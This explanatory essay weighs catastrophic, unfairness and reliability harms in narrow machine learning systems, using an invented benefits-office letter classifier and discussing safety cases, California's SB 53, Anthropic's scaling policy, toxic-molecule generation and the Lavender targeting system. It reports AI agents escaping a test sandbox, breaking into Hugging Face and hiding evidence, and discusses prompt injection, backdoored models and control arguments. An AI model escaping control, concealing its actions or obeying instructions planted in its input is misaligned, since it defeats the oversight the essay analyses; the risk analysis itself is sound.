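# Catastrophic risk, unfairness and unreliability in narrow machine learning systems: how to weigh them

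## Narrow systems and the three kinds of harm

A narrow system is a machine learning system that an organisation builds and uses for one bounded task, with a fixed kind of output such as a label or a number. Much of the machine learning in daily use is narrow. Banks use it to score card payments for fraud, hospitals to rank patients by how likely they are to return, and post rooms to sort letters. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry with the same trained network.

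Narrow systems can do harm because their output is wrong, or because their decisions and errors affect some people more than others. Public debate about AI has also raised the question of whether such a system could contribute to a catastrophe. The organisation that uses a system (its deployer, often not the provider that built it) has limited staff and money for monitoring, and has to decide how to divide them among these three harms.

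### From a text to an action

A text classifier is a narrow system that takes a text and returns a label or a score. Its developers start from examples that people have labelled, such as several thousand old letters that clerks marked as urgent or not urgent. Software turns each letter into numbers. The simplest designs count words; newer ones use a neural network to represent each word together with its context. Training then adjusts weights until the scores fit the clerks' labels as closely as the design allows.

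For the simple design the calculation is short:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x values are the word counts in one letter, the w values are the weights from training, and b is a starting value, low when urgent letters are rare. The formula converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that b is −4, that "eviction" has a weight of 3 and "tomorrow" a weight of 2, and that no other word counts. A letter with neither word scores about 0.02. A letter with both has a sum of 1 and scores 0.73. A letter saying "the landlord puts us outside on Friday" also scores 0.02, although any clerk would recognise the same emergency in it. The calculation contains only weights for words that went with the label in old letters, and nothing in it represents an emergency.

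Before a score leads to a decision, someone chooses a cut-off, and the software flags every letter that scores at or above it. A lower cut-off catches more of the urgent letters but also flags more ordinary ones. Training does not determine the right cut-off, which depends on how much a late reply harms a claimant and how much an hour of a clerk's time costs the office. Someone then acts on the flag or its absence, for example by opening the letter first, freezing a payment or calling a patient in.

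How much harm an error does depends mostly on how the system's output is used, so the same error rate can be trivial in one place and serious in another. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives the example of software that scores students' writing. Slight inaccuracy matters little when the software only gives feedback on ungraded homework. It matters more when the software grades school assignments, and a great deal in national exams, where a small error can make a student lose a university place. The paper uses the definition of risk from ISO, the international standards body, which combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood, and an error rate measures only the likelihood.

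### An invented example: letters to a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 200,000 letters a year. Of these, 8,000 are urgent because the writer is about to lose their home or has no money for food, and a reply from the ordinary queue would come too late. A small text classifier scores every letter and flags some of them. Clerks open the flagged letters first, then the rest in order of arrival.

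Over the year the classifier flags 12,000 letters, of which 7,200 are urgent and 4,800 are not. The 4,800 are false alarms, or false positives, which are cases that the system flagged but should not have. There are also 800 misses, or false negatives, which are cases that the system should have flagged but did not.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,200 | 4,800 (false alarms) | 12,000 |
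| Not flagged | 800 (misses) | 187,200 | 188,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 192,000 | 200,000 |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases the system should have flagged, which is 800 out of 8,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 7,200 out of 12,000, or 60%. A clerk working through the flagged letters notices the precision, because two in five turn out to be ordinary. The miss rate matters to a claimant with an eviction notice, whose letter could be missed even if precision is high.

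Vendors and managers may prefer to quote accuracy, the share of all letters that the system sorts correctly, which here is 97.2%. But a program that never flagged anything would reach 96%, because 96% of the letters are not urgent, and it would miss all 8,000 that are. Developers also usually measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled examples kept back from training. This assumes that the texts arriving in real use resemble the training examples, and Tan and colleagues note that the assumption often fails. A new benefit or a redesigned form would be enough to change what people write to the office.

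The office also finds false alarms much more easily than misses. A clerk who opens a false alarm recognises it within a minute. Misses make up about one in every 235 of the 188,000 unflagged letters, and the office discovers one only when a clerk reaches it in the ordinary queue or the claimant telephones in distress. A real office would not know there were 800 misses unless somebody had looked for them.

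### Reliability harm and fairness harm

Reliability harm is harm to anyone caused by wrong output from the system. The tenant whose letter waits in the ordinary queue until after the eviction has suffered it. False alarms cause a milder form, because 4,800 ordinary letters in the flagged pile take up clerks' time and delay the urgent letters behind them. Reliability harm also includes harm from a classifier that worked well when the office bought it but has since lost accuracy because the letters changed.

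The word "anyone" matters because software engineers have traditionally considered risks to a narrower group. Tan and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of software risks and found that the lists dealt mainly with threats to the organisation or its project. In one taxonomy of twelve risks, only safety concerned the effect on users, society or the environment. In another, with sixty-four entries, only safety and human factors addressed risks to users. A benefits office that kept records this way would log the hours lost to false alarms but very little about the 800 people whose letters were delayed.

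Fairness harm is harm that falls more heavily on some groups because of how the system makes decisions or mistakes. People writing in a second language send 20,000 of the office's letters, of which 800 are urgent. The classifier misses 200 of those urgent letters, or 25%. Everyone else sends 7,200 urgent letters, of which it misses 600, or 8.3%. The classifier is therefore three times as likely to miss an urgent letter from someone writing in a second language. Urgent letters make up 4% of the post from each group, so a difference in need does not explain the gap.

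The toy calculation with "eviction" and "tomorrow" suggests how this can happen. If second-language writers sent few of the letters used in training, the weights fit other people's phrases. Tan and colleagues warn that when automated agents replace staff at essential services, developers may train them on the prestige variety of a language, while the people who most need welfare services speak only a colloquial one. They add that harm becomes more likely and more frequent when people cannot opt out. Benefits claimants are in this position because they have no competing office to go to. Group error rates also do not measure how much a single error hurts. Tan and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a score for each group does not reflect the harm of arresting an innocent person whom the software has misidentified.

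One error can be both a reliability harm and a fairness harm. Each of the 200 second-language writers asked for urgent help and did not get it in time, which would be a reliability harm even if every group had the same miss rate. But at the other writers' rate, the classifier would have missed about 67 of these letters instead of 200, and the excess of about 133 is the fairness harm. Nobody can identify which letters make up the excess, because it exists only in the comparison between groups. A complaints team could therefore correct every case it received without noticing the pattern.

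Unreliability and unfairness also occur separately. A faulty scanner that blanked pages at random would harm claimants without singling out any group. A classifier can also match its labels perfectly and still be unfair. If clerks had never marked carers' letters about missed payments as urgent, a classifier trained on their labels would do the same, with no recorded errors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web report of a 2026 survey of 272 experts, lists two separate risks, both of which count as fairness harm as defined above. "Unequal performance across groups" is accuracy that depends on group membership. "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" is unequal treatment of people, often on the basis of characteristics such as race or gender.

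### What counts as a catastrophe

People who work on AI risk roughly agree that catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death or economic collapse, but they set very different thresholds for it.

The experts in the MIT survey rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and privacy. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Intangible harm alone can therefore qualify, without any deaths, which matters when interpreting the panel's estimate that 18 of 24 AI risks carry at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

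California's legislature set a far lower threshold in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which it enacted in September 2025. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* shortens this to more than 50 deaths, which omits serious injuries and makes the threshold look higher than it is.

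The count of victims is only part of the test. In the incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

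It must also be a frontier model, which means a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The letter classifier meets none of these conditions. If the office used a frontier model to sort its letters, the act's duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents, would fall on the company that trained the model, not on the office. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

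SB 53 therefore doesn't settle whether fifty deaths from a narrow system are a catastrophe, because the legislature did not consider that question. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it was still referring to foundation models. The number 50 is also arbitrary. The threshold was more than 100 people when the California Assembly analysed an earlier draft, and legislators had halved it by the time the Assembly analysed the amended bill.

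A third definition comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), which set out the safeguards it would apply as its models grew more capable, defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. In a footnote, the company acknowledged the importance of broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, but put them outside the policy's scope. It has since dropped the figures. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July 2026, gives the term its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. The company deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate documents.

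| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, 2026 | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Figures are examples; intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation also counts |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident, frontier model, one of the listed kinds of conduct |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Directly caused by the model |
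| Anthropic, 2026 | No figure | No figure | Existential threats, destabilised global systems |

The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is 20,000 times California's when measured in people and 100 times California's when measured in money. The two definitions also imply different ratios of money to people. SB 53's thresholds work out to $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, and the survey's to $100,000 for each death. These look like round numbers chosen to suit each document's purpose, and a claim that some system "could not cause a catastrophe" means little until the speaker names a threshold. In the unrealistically extreme case that all 800 of the benefits office's misses ended in serious injury, the total would be sixteen times California's threshold, though spread over a year and so not a single incident, and less than a thousandth of the survey's.

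### The origin of "no meaningful catastrophic risk"

The post announcing Anthropic's 2023 policy described a class of systems "which pose no meaningful catastrophic risk", a phrase that seems to offer a way to avoid the arithmetic. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. These systems were at the lowest level, ASL-1, and the post gave a 2018 large language model and an AI system that only plays chess as examples. The policy's own table used stronger wording, describing models that "manifestly and obviously pose no risk of catastrophe". Anthropic required no storage or deployment measures for these models. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

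Anthropic's two examples of ASL-1 systems are safe for different reasons. A chess program can beat any human player but can do nothing else. A language model from 2018 could write about many subjects but was too weak to give anyone dangerous help. Anthropic gave no test for deciding whether another system resembles either one closely enough. It did not mention text classifiers under ASL-1, though elsewhere in the policy it said it was running one to identify harmful prompts and harmful output from Claude. Such a classifier is as narrow as a chess program, but the consequences of its failure depend on what it was meant to stop.

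The ASL-1 label also did not cover unfairness or unreliability. Anthropic's policy dealt only with catastrophic risk, and the company described its work on bias and reliable systems as complementary to it. The benefits office's classifier could clearly qualify as ASL-1 and still miss a quarter of the urgent letters from second-language writers.

Anthropic soon dropped ASL-1. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. The glossary starts at ASL-2, the default standard for all of the company's models, and the document never mentions ASL-1. Anthropic explained the general change as a way to tie safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad model categories. It gave no separate reason for dropping ASL-1, but probably did so because the level required no safeguards and therefore had no use under the new definition.

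Anthropic kept loosening the scheme. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define each next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Its version list (Anthropic, 2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. In that version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the levels survive only as names for the protections around existing models. For future capabilities, the company now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe, and version 3.4 keeps that approach. Someone who calls a letter classifier "ASL-1" today is using a category that Anthropic dropped in October 2024 and that never had a procedure for checking whether a system belonged in it.

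## Checking whether a system could cause a catastrophe

Because the ASL-1 label came without a test, a deployer has to check for itself whether its system could cause a catastrophe. It can examine, one at a time, the steps that would lead from the system's output to catastrophic harm. If a necessary step cannot happen, the system cannot cause a catastrophe in that way.

Researchers have developed methods for this mainly with the largest models in mind. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides a route to catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one example, the hazard is a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of such an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin adds that risk management is less mature downstream of the frontier models,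 which is where most deployers are. A benefits office can use the idea of a route without most of the rest of the method.

### Describing the system

Every later answer depends on how the system is described at the start. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask developers to first describe what they propose to deploy and the setting it will operate in, counting human staff and ordinary software as part of the system. The benefits office should therefore describe its classifier together with the queue and the clerks.

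| Question | The benefits office's answer | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system output? | One score per letter, then a flag or no flag | A written reason or a draft reply |
| Who or what acts on the output? | Clerks, who open flagged letters first | Software that pays or refuses claims on the strength of a flag |
| How many cases does it touch? | 200,000 letters a year | Use by every benefits office in the country |
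| Can anyone undo the effects? | The place in the queue, yes; an eviction, often not | Clerks no longer opening unflagged letters |
| Which model underlies it? | A small one, trained on the office's own letters | A switch to a large language model |

Two of these answers are easy to get wrong. A clerk who follows every flag without thinking gives the score as much power as an automatic program would, so "a human acts on it" is true but uninformative until someone has watched the clerks work. The question of whether a mistake can be undone applies to the claimant as well as the software. Moving a letter to the front of the queue takes seconds, but it doesn't help a tenant who has already lost the flat.

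### Four conditions

To cause a catastrophe, a system needs at least one of two sources of harm. The first is hazardous knowledge or design ability, meaning that its output would help somebody make a weapon or attack a computer network. The system need not act itself, because a person can do the rest. The second is power to act, which a system has when its output moves money, machinery or people without anyone making a real decision in between.

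Whichever source applies, the harm must also reach many people at once. Where it falls only on the people whose cases the system handles, and each case concerns one person, the deployer can put a ceiling on it:

people affected ≤ cases per day × days until someone corrects the error

The ceiling does not work for hazardous knowledge, because a single answer about a pathogen could harm people who have never heard of the system.

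The remaining condition is that nobody would notice the harm and stop it in time. To stop it, someone has to see a sign of the harm, have the authority to switch the system off, and do so before the damage is done. Many deployers could name someone with that authority. Noticing the harm is harder, as the benefits office's 800 unnoticed misses suggest.

A system fails the screen if it has either source of harm, can reach many people, and has no dependable stopping point. Failing means only that the system needs a proper investigation, so it makes sense to count a doubtful answer as a failure.

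The deployer should go through the conditions twice, once assuming the system works as intended and once assuming it gets things wrong. Chin makes the same distinction between models that succeed at something people do not want and models that fail at something they do want. The distinction matters most for safeguard classifiers, which are meant to stop dangerous requests, orders or content. Even if such a classifier gives nobody hazardous knowledge, its failure may open a route to catastrophe.

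### Where the routes break for the letter classifier

Misuse is the quickest route to close. Somebody who wanted help with a weapon could post a question to the benefits office, and the classifier would return a number between 0 and 1. A thief who copied the whole model would get a list of words and weights that is good for sorting letters to a benefits office. (If the thief took the training letters too, that would be a serious breach of privacy, which is a different harm.)

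The classifier also has very little power to act. It cannot refuse a claim, stop a payment or contact anyone, and every letter still reaches a clerk eventually.

If a faulty update caused a mass failure in which the classifier flagged nothing for a month, all of that month's urgent letters, about 667, would wait in the ordinary queue, compared with about 67 in a normal month. For the 600 extra delays to exceed California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, about one in twelve would have to result in a death or serious injury. This is unlikely but possible, since some of the writers have no money for food. However, clerks normally receive about 1,000 flagged letters a month, so they would notice on the first morning that none had arrived and could stop the failure before it caused that much harm.

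A partial failure is harder to spot. If the classifier caught 300 urgent letters a month instead of 600 and raised its usual 400 false alarms, clerks would still have 700 flagged letters to open, and they might attribute the drop to a quiet month. Over a year the office would delay 3,600 more urgent letters than it does now. The office does not know how many of those delays would end in serious injury. Someone who tampered with the weights so that one group's letters never scored highly could cause the same kind of slow damage.

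None of this comes near the MIT survey's threshold. The office could reach it only if every letter it received for more than five years led to the writer's death, so the classifier passes the screen at that threshold on its size alone. At a threshold of fifty people, it passes partly because clerks would notice a total failure. A deployer using that lower threshold should make sure that somebody would also notice a partial failure.

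### The inability argument

Writers on safety cases would call most of this reasoning about the letter classifier an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and railways already write them, and AI researchers have been adapting the method. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as the claim that a system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a system too weak to cause serious harm even if it attempts to.

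Clymer and colleagues explain the idea with the example of stealing a diamond. An infant who cannot walk will not steal it, even if nobody guards it. A robber in jail will not steal it either, but only while the jail holds him. They call the second kind of reasoning a control argument because it depends on restrictions that somebody has to maintain.

For a large model, their inability argument has six premises:

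1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to do harm with the system, has identified strategies that could cause unacceptable outcomes if nobody restricted the system at all.
2. The red team has designed safe stand-in tasks, such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.
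4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as users and the system itself would be.

Each premise can be false. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability, and that a red team will inevitably miss some threats. They therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the dangerous task, since a model that fails those is far from being able to do the task itself. Even GPT-2, a weak language model by today's standards, needs such a margin. They think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe but find it difficult to rule out that later additions could make it dangerous.

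The letter classifier needs much less evidence, because its design establishes most of the premises. Fine-tuning would change the score but could never produce a paragraph of advice, so the classifier has no hidden ability to bring out. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code alone.

But a score is harmless only while nobody connects it to something dangerous. The same formula could open a valve or cut off a payment. Clymer and colleagues limit the inability claim to settings the system could realistically end up in, and for a narrow system the argument depends mostly on which settings those are. The argument covers the classifier only as the office described it, and not its use by a ministry that later stops payments to people whose letters score low, or by a crisis line that buys the software to decide which callers to ring back.

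Safety-case writers deal with this by limiting how long the argument is valid. Clymer and colleagues tie each case to a deployment window and want a new assessment before anyone extends it. Goemans and colleagues want developers to specify the deployment context and write down in advance how they will revise the case when circumstances change. For a small office, the third column of the table above could serve as that written plan. The office would repeat the screen if one of the listed changes happened.

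A check can also miss routes to catastrophe that nobody thought of. Goemans and colleagues state the assumption that the list of risks is complete as a separate claim that needs its own support, and they write down "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Clymer and colleagues go further and want independent experts to write a "risk case" against the system. They cite the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, whose author proposed risk cases because safety cases can leave out important dangers without the assessors noticing. A benefits office hardly needs a panel of experts, but it could ask a clerk and someone from a claimants' charity to spend an afternoon trying to prove the description wrong.

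### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

It is no longer safe to assume that frontier models cannot escape to an unmonitored server. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems were unable to do this. In July 2026, however, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of several models, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, when AI agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and examines the result.

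The agents met the conditions that the letter classifier does not. They had hazardous ability, which OpenAI called "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". They had tools and obtained a connection to the open internet. They also had long tasks and a great deal of computing power for them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a single weekend. The letter classifier does one calculation per letter and stops. It has no tools or network connection of its own, and it carries over nothing between letters that could become a plan.

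Nobody stopped the agents in time, either. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. The number of agents probably made them harder to stop. *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that around 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions.

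The incident was not a catastrophe by any of the definitions in use. Avcioglu lists four private code repositories among the agents' downloads and no loss of OpenAI customer data, and OpenAI stressed that the test conditions differed from its normal production environment. But the incident does show a weakness in screening systems by description. The agents were in a sandbox, an environment that, according to Fortune (2026), gives a model no internet access and often only limited tools. Anyone answering the five questions before the test would have written "no internet access", and that would have been wrong by the end of the weekend. The description of a capable agent has to include what the agent could obtain as well as what its operators gave it. The letter classifier does not have this problem because it could not use an internet connection.

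### When the classifier is a large language model

In 2026, an office that wants to sort letters by urgency may never train its own classifier. It can send each letter to a large language model and tell it to answer "urgent" or "not urgent". The clerks see the same flag that a purpose-built classifier would give them, but it comes from a general-purpose model.

Very little of the safety-case literature covers this arrangement. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which is about models that might covertly pursue their own goals, addresses it most clearly, in an aside. It says that an argument from inability can be absolute or hold only in one setting. For example, a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them if it were deployed as a classifier without a scratchpad (a space for writing out intermediate steps).

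The restriction removes more risk if software enforces it than if the office merely instructs the model to reply with one word. With only an instruction, the model can still reply with something else, and a letter that contains its own instructions may cause it to. If the office's software accepts only the two permitted labels and discards everything else, the worst any letter can produce is a wrong label. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so the labels for 200,000 letters carry at most 25 kilobytes a year, roughly 4,000 words of English, and someone would have to decode the sequence of labels to extract it. Neither a dangerous recipe nor an attack on a network can realistically get out this way.

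The restriction also limits the damage from a model that somebody has corrupted. In an experiment cited in the paper on scheming, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions. A model with a similar hidden trigger could mislabel the letters that contained it. That would be bad for the people who wrote them, but the model would have no code to sabotage.

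In Clymer and colleagues' terms, though, the office has moved from an inability argument to a control argument. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a control argument has to establish that restrictions stop the system from using its dangerous capabilities, that nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and that nobody will steal its weights. The office's account with the provider is a further weak point. The restriction to labels is in the office's own software, so anyone who obtains the account's credentials may be able to use the model without it.

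A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, so a provider that points to refusals has not shown that its model lacks the ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups refusal training with the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, giving both as examples of intrinsic arguments. They should be separated. To show inability, Clymer and colleagues require that the system fail even after somebody has trained it to succeed. They would class reliable refusal as trustworthiness, which is a claim about how a capable system behaves. OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards for the July test, which shows that a developer can weaken such behaviour when it wants to.

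The office could undo its restriction in small, reasonable steps. Clerks might ask for a one-sentence reason with each flag, so the model produces free text again, although only staff can see it. A manager then has the model draft replies and lets the simple ones go out unread. Now a stranger can write to the benefits office with a question unrelated to benefits and may get the model's answer by post. Later the office gives the model access to claimants' records and the ability to issue emergency payments, so it can act on instructions that arrive in the mail. Whether the system then fails the screen depends on the model, the tools and the checks around them, but the original argument for its safety no longer holds. The scheming paper warns that human auditors become less vigilant over long periods without incidents, and this is likely to happen with a sorting system that has run for two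 years without trouble.

Other risks stay with the provider, because the benefits office has no influence over what the model helps other customers do. Chin reports that frontier developers' safety frameworks generally include tests of dangerous capabilities, and that the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists weapons, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour as the areas of consensus. The office could not run such tests. When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, for example, it promised to withhold models at its ASL-3 level if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. The company has since rewritten that policy, but the work still falls to whoever trains the model and guards its weights.

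Anyone can download an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers cannot effectively take one offline after release, because people can copy and redistribute it. The office can control which version it runs, but no provider can withdraw a dangerous one. Whether or not the model is open-weight, the office remains responsible for the output format, the tools, the credentials and every wrong label.

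### Ngo's questions about narrow AI

The screen looks at one system at a time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has taken a wider view and asked which dangers from advanced AI would remain even if no AI were an autonomous agent with general capabilities. He warned that his analysis was very speculative, and it ended in four questions:

- What makes global totalitarianism more likely?
- What makes conflict between great powers more likely?
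- What makes misuse of AI more likely or more harmful?
- What vulnerabilities may arise for AIs that matter morally, or for digital copies of human minds?

Only the question about misuse resembles the screen. The others are about what governments and societies do with many systems, so a deployer cannot answer them from a description of its own system.

Ngo expected ordinary mechanisms to deal with several of the dangers he considered. One was that a single AI system might run an essential service such as the electricity grid, so that one bug or virus could cause severe disruption. He expected people to take precautions because the danger is fairly predictable and they already distrust AI and doubt its robustness. He compared addictive AI products to heroin, which most people avoid because they know what it does, and concluded that these products could become a large public health problem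 without being a catastrophic threat. If AI could manipulate individual politicians, he expected lawmakers to ban it quickly, since the most valuable targets would be members of the elite. He was less confident about mass propaganda, which would be harder to suppress and would reach people who take fewer precautions.

He is most optimistic about harms that people will notice, such as power cuts, or that politicians will notice because they are the ones threatened. But noticing a failure does not guarantee a good repair. One reader, who disclaimed any knowledge of finance, replied with the example of the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. Regulators wrote new rules afterwards, but these failed to protect investors in August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the assets they held.

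Ngo's question about totalitarianism also applies, in a small way, to the letter classifier. It scores everything claimants write to the office. If clerks labelled a few thousand old letters as hostile or not hostile to the government, the same software could learn to flag critics instead of emergencies, with no change to the formula and no new hazardous ability. One office doing this would not be a catastrophe, but a state that did it with all its correspondence could surveil people cheaply. Ngo thought the most effective direct response to this kind of danger would be to apply existing approaches, such as laws against mass surveillance, to new uses of AI.

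## Narrow systems that can contribute to mass harm

The letter classifier passes the screen, but other systems that are just as narrow can fail it. Software that predicts whether molecules are toxic contains hazardous knowledge. Software that scores people as military targets has power to act if soldiers follow its scores without much thought. A social network's ranking and moderation systems can reach a whole country at once, and a safeguard classifier may be the last check that stops a stranger from getting something dangerous.

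Mass harm here means death or serious injury for hundreds of people or more. This is above California's threshold of 50 but far below the MIT survey's threshold of one million. Such harm is still hypothetical for toxicity models and safeguard classifiers. In Gaza and Myanmar, thousands of people have died, but people dispute how much the software contributed.

### Software that proposes toxic molecules

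A toxicity model predicts whether a molecule is likely to poison people, so that chemists can discard bad drug candidates early. On its own, it is as limited as the letter classifier, since it takes in one molecule and returns a prediction. Drug companies combine such models with software that proposes new molecules.

The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited one of these companies, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how its technology could be misused. The company's researchers said they had never considered this before. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers used their own software to look for toxic molecules, and within hours it had proposed 40,000. These included a known nerve agent and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. Fabio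 Urbina and his co-authors published the result in 2022 as a warning to their field.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that nobody made or tested any of the predicted molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug company's software and how many candidates it would then produce, but it did not show that any particular new molecule was poisonous. The precision of the list is unknown, because nobody can responsibly check 40,000 suspected poisons the way a benefits office can count its false alarms by opening the flagged letters.

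To turn a prediction into a weapon, someone would also have to choose a candidate, make it, put it into a usable form and deliver it, and the software does none of this. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the study, the computational chemist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that misuse was easy and said that people in the field had long known it. But he put the chance of an AI-generated chemical agent ever posing more than a theoretical threat at "very, very low". The models cannot reliably judge whether anyone could make a compound at a reasonable cost, and toxicity is only one of the things a weapon requires. He also saw no need for new agents, because the existing ones are lethal enough. He worried that alarming headlines would lead to rules that obstruct medical research without stopping a determined state.

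His point about existing agents is persuasive for states with chemists and laboratories, which gain little from the model. It is less reassuring about people without that expertise, because it assumes the later steps will stay difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group advising the OPCW, the body that oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, examined whether they will. The group took the Urbina study as evidence that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise people need to explore hazardous chemicals. It also noted that automated laboratories are becoming more modular and easier to operate remotely, although most are still in advanced research settings. If these laboratories spread, chemical work may depend less on experts' practical skill.

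The physical steps are therefore still a barrier to mass harm from the toxicity model, though they may become a less dependable one. Urbina and his co-authors warned that many firms make molecules to order and that few checks prevent them from making new, extremely toxic ones. The developer can decide who uses its software, but once a user has a list of toxic molecules, it has to rely on other people to prevent harm. The working group did see a defensive use for the same technology, which is to identify chemicals of concern before anyone tries to make them.

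### Scoring people as military targets

In April 2024 the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called Lavender that the Israeli army had used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a cut-off became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

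This is close to what the letter classifier does, with people in place of letters.

The reported error rate comes from a hand check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system. In the benefits office example's terms, 90% is the precision, much higher than the letter classifier's 60%. But 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The sources did not give the exact sample size. If it was 300, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

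Even that range assumes that the sample represented later use, and there are reasons to doubt it. One senior officer said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training examples included civil defence workers. The war may also have changed what the data meant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists frequent changes of phone or address among the signs that could raise a person's score in such a system. As *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) observes, people in a devastated territory change phones and move house to survive. The article adds that Human Rights Watch could not fully establish which inputs Lavender used, and that nobody has independently audited the error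 rate.

People decided how to act on Lavender's scores. The officers said that for junior militants they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One described himself as "a stamp of approval". Other software then tracked marked people and alerted the army when they entered their homes, and automated estimates of how many civilians were inside were sometimes wrong. Two sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Under such a rule, a strike on a correctly identified operative could still kill his whole family, so a perfectly accurate classifier would not have prevented those deaths. Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks of the war, but the published accounts do not establish how many died because Lavender had marked someone.

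The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, and that the army has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

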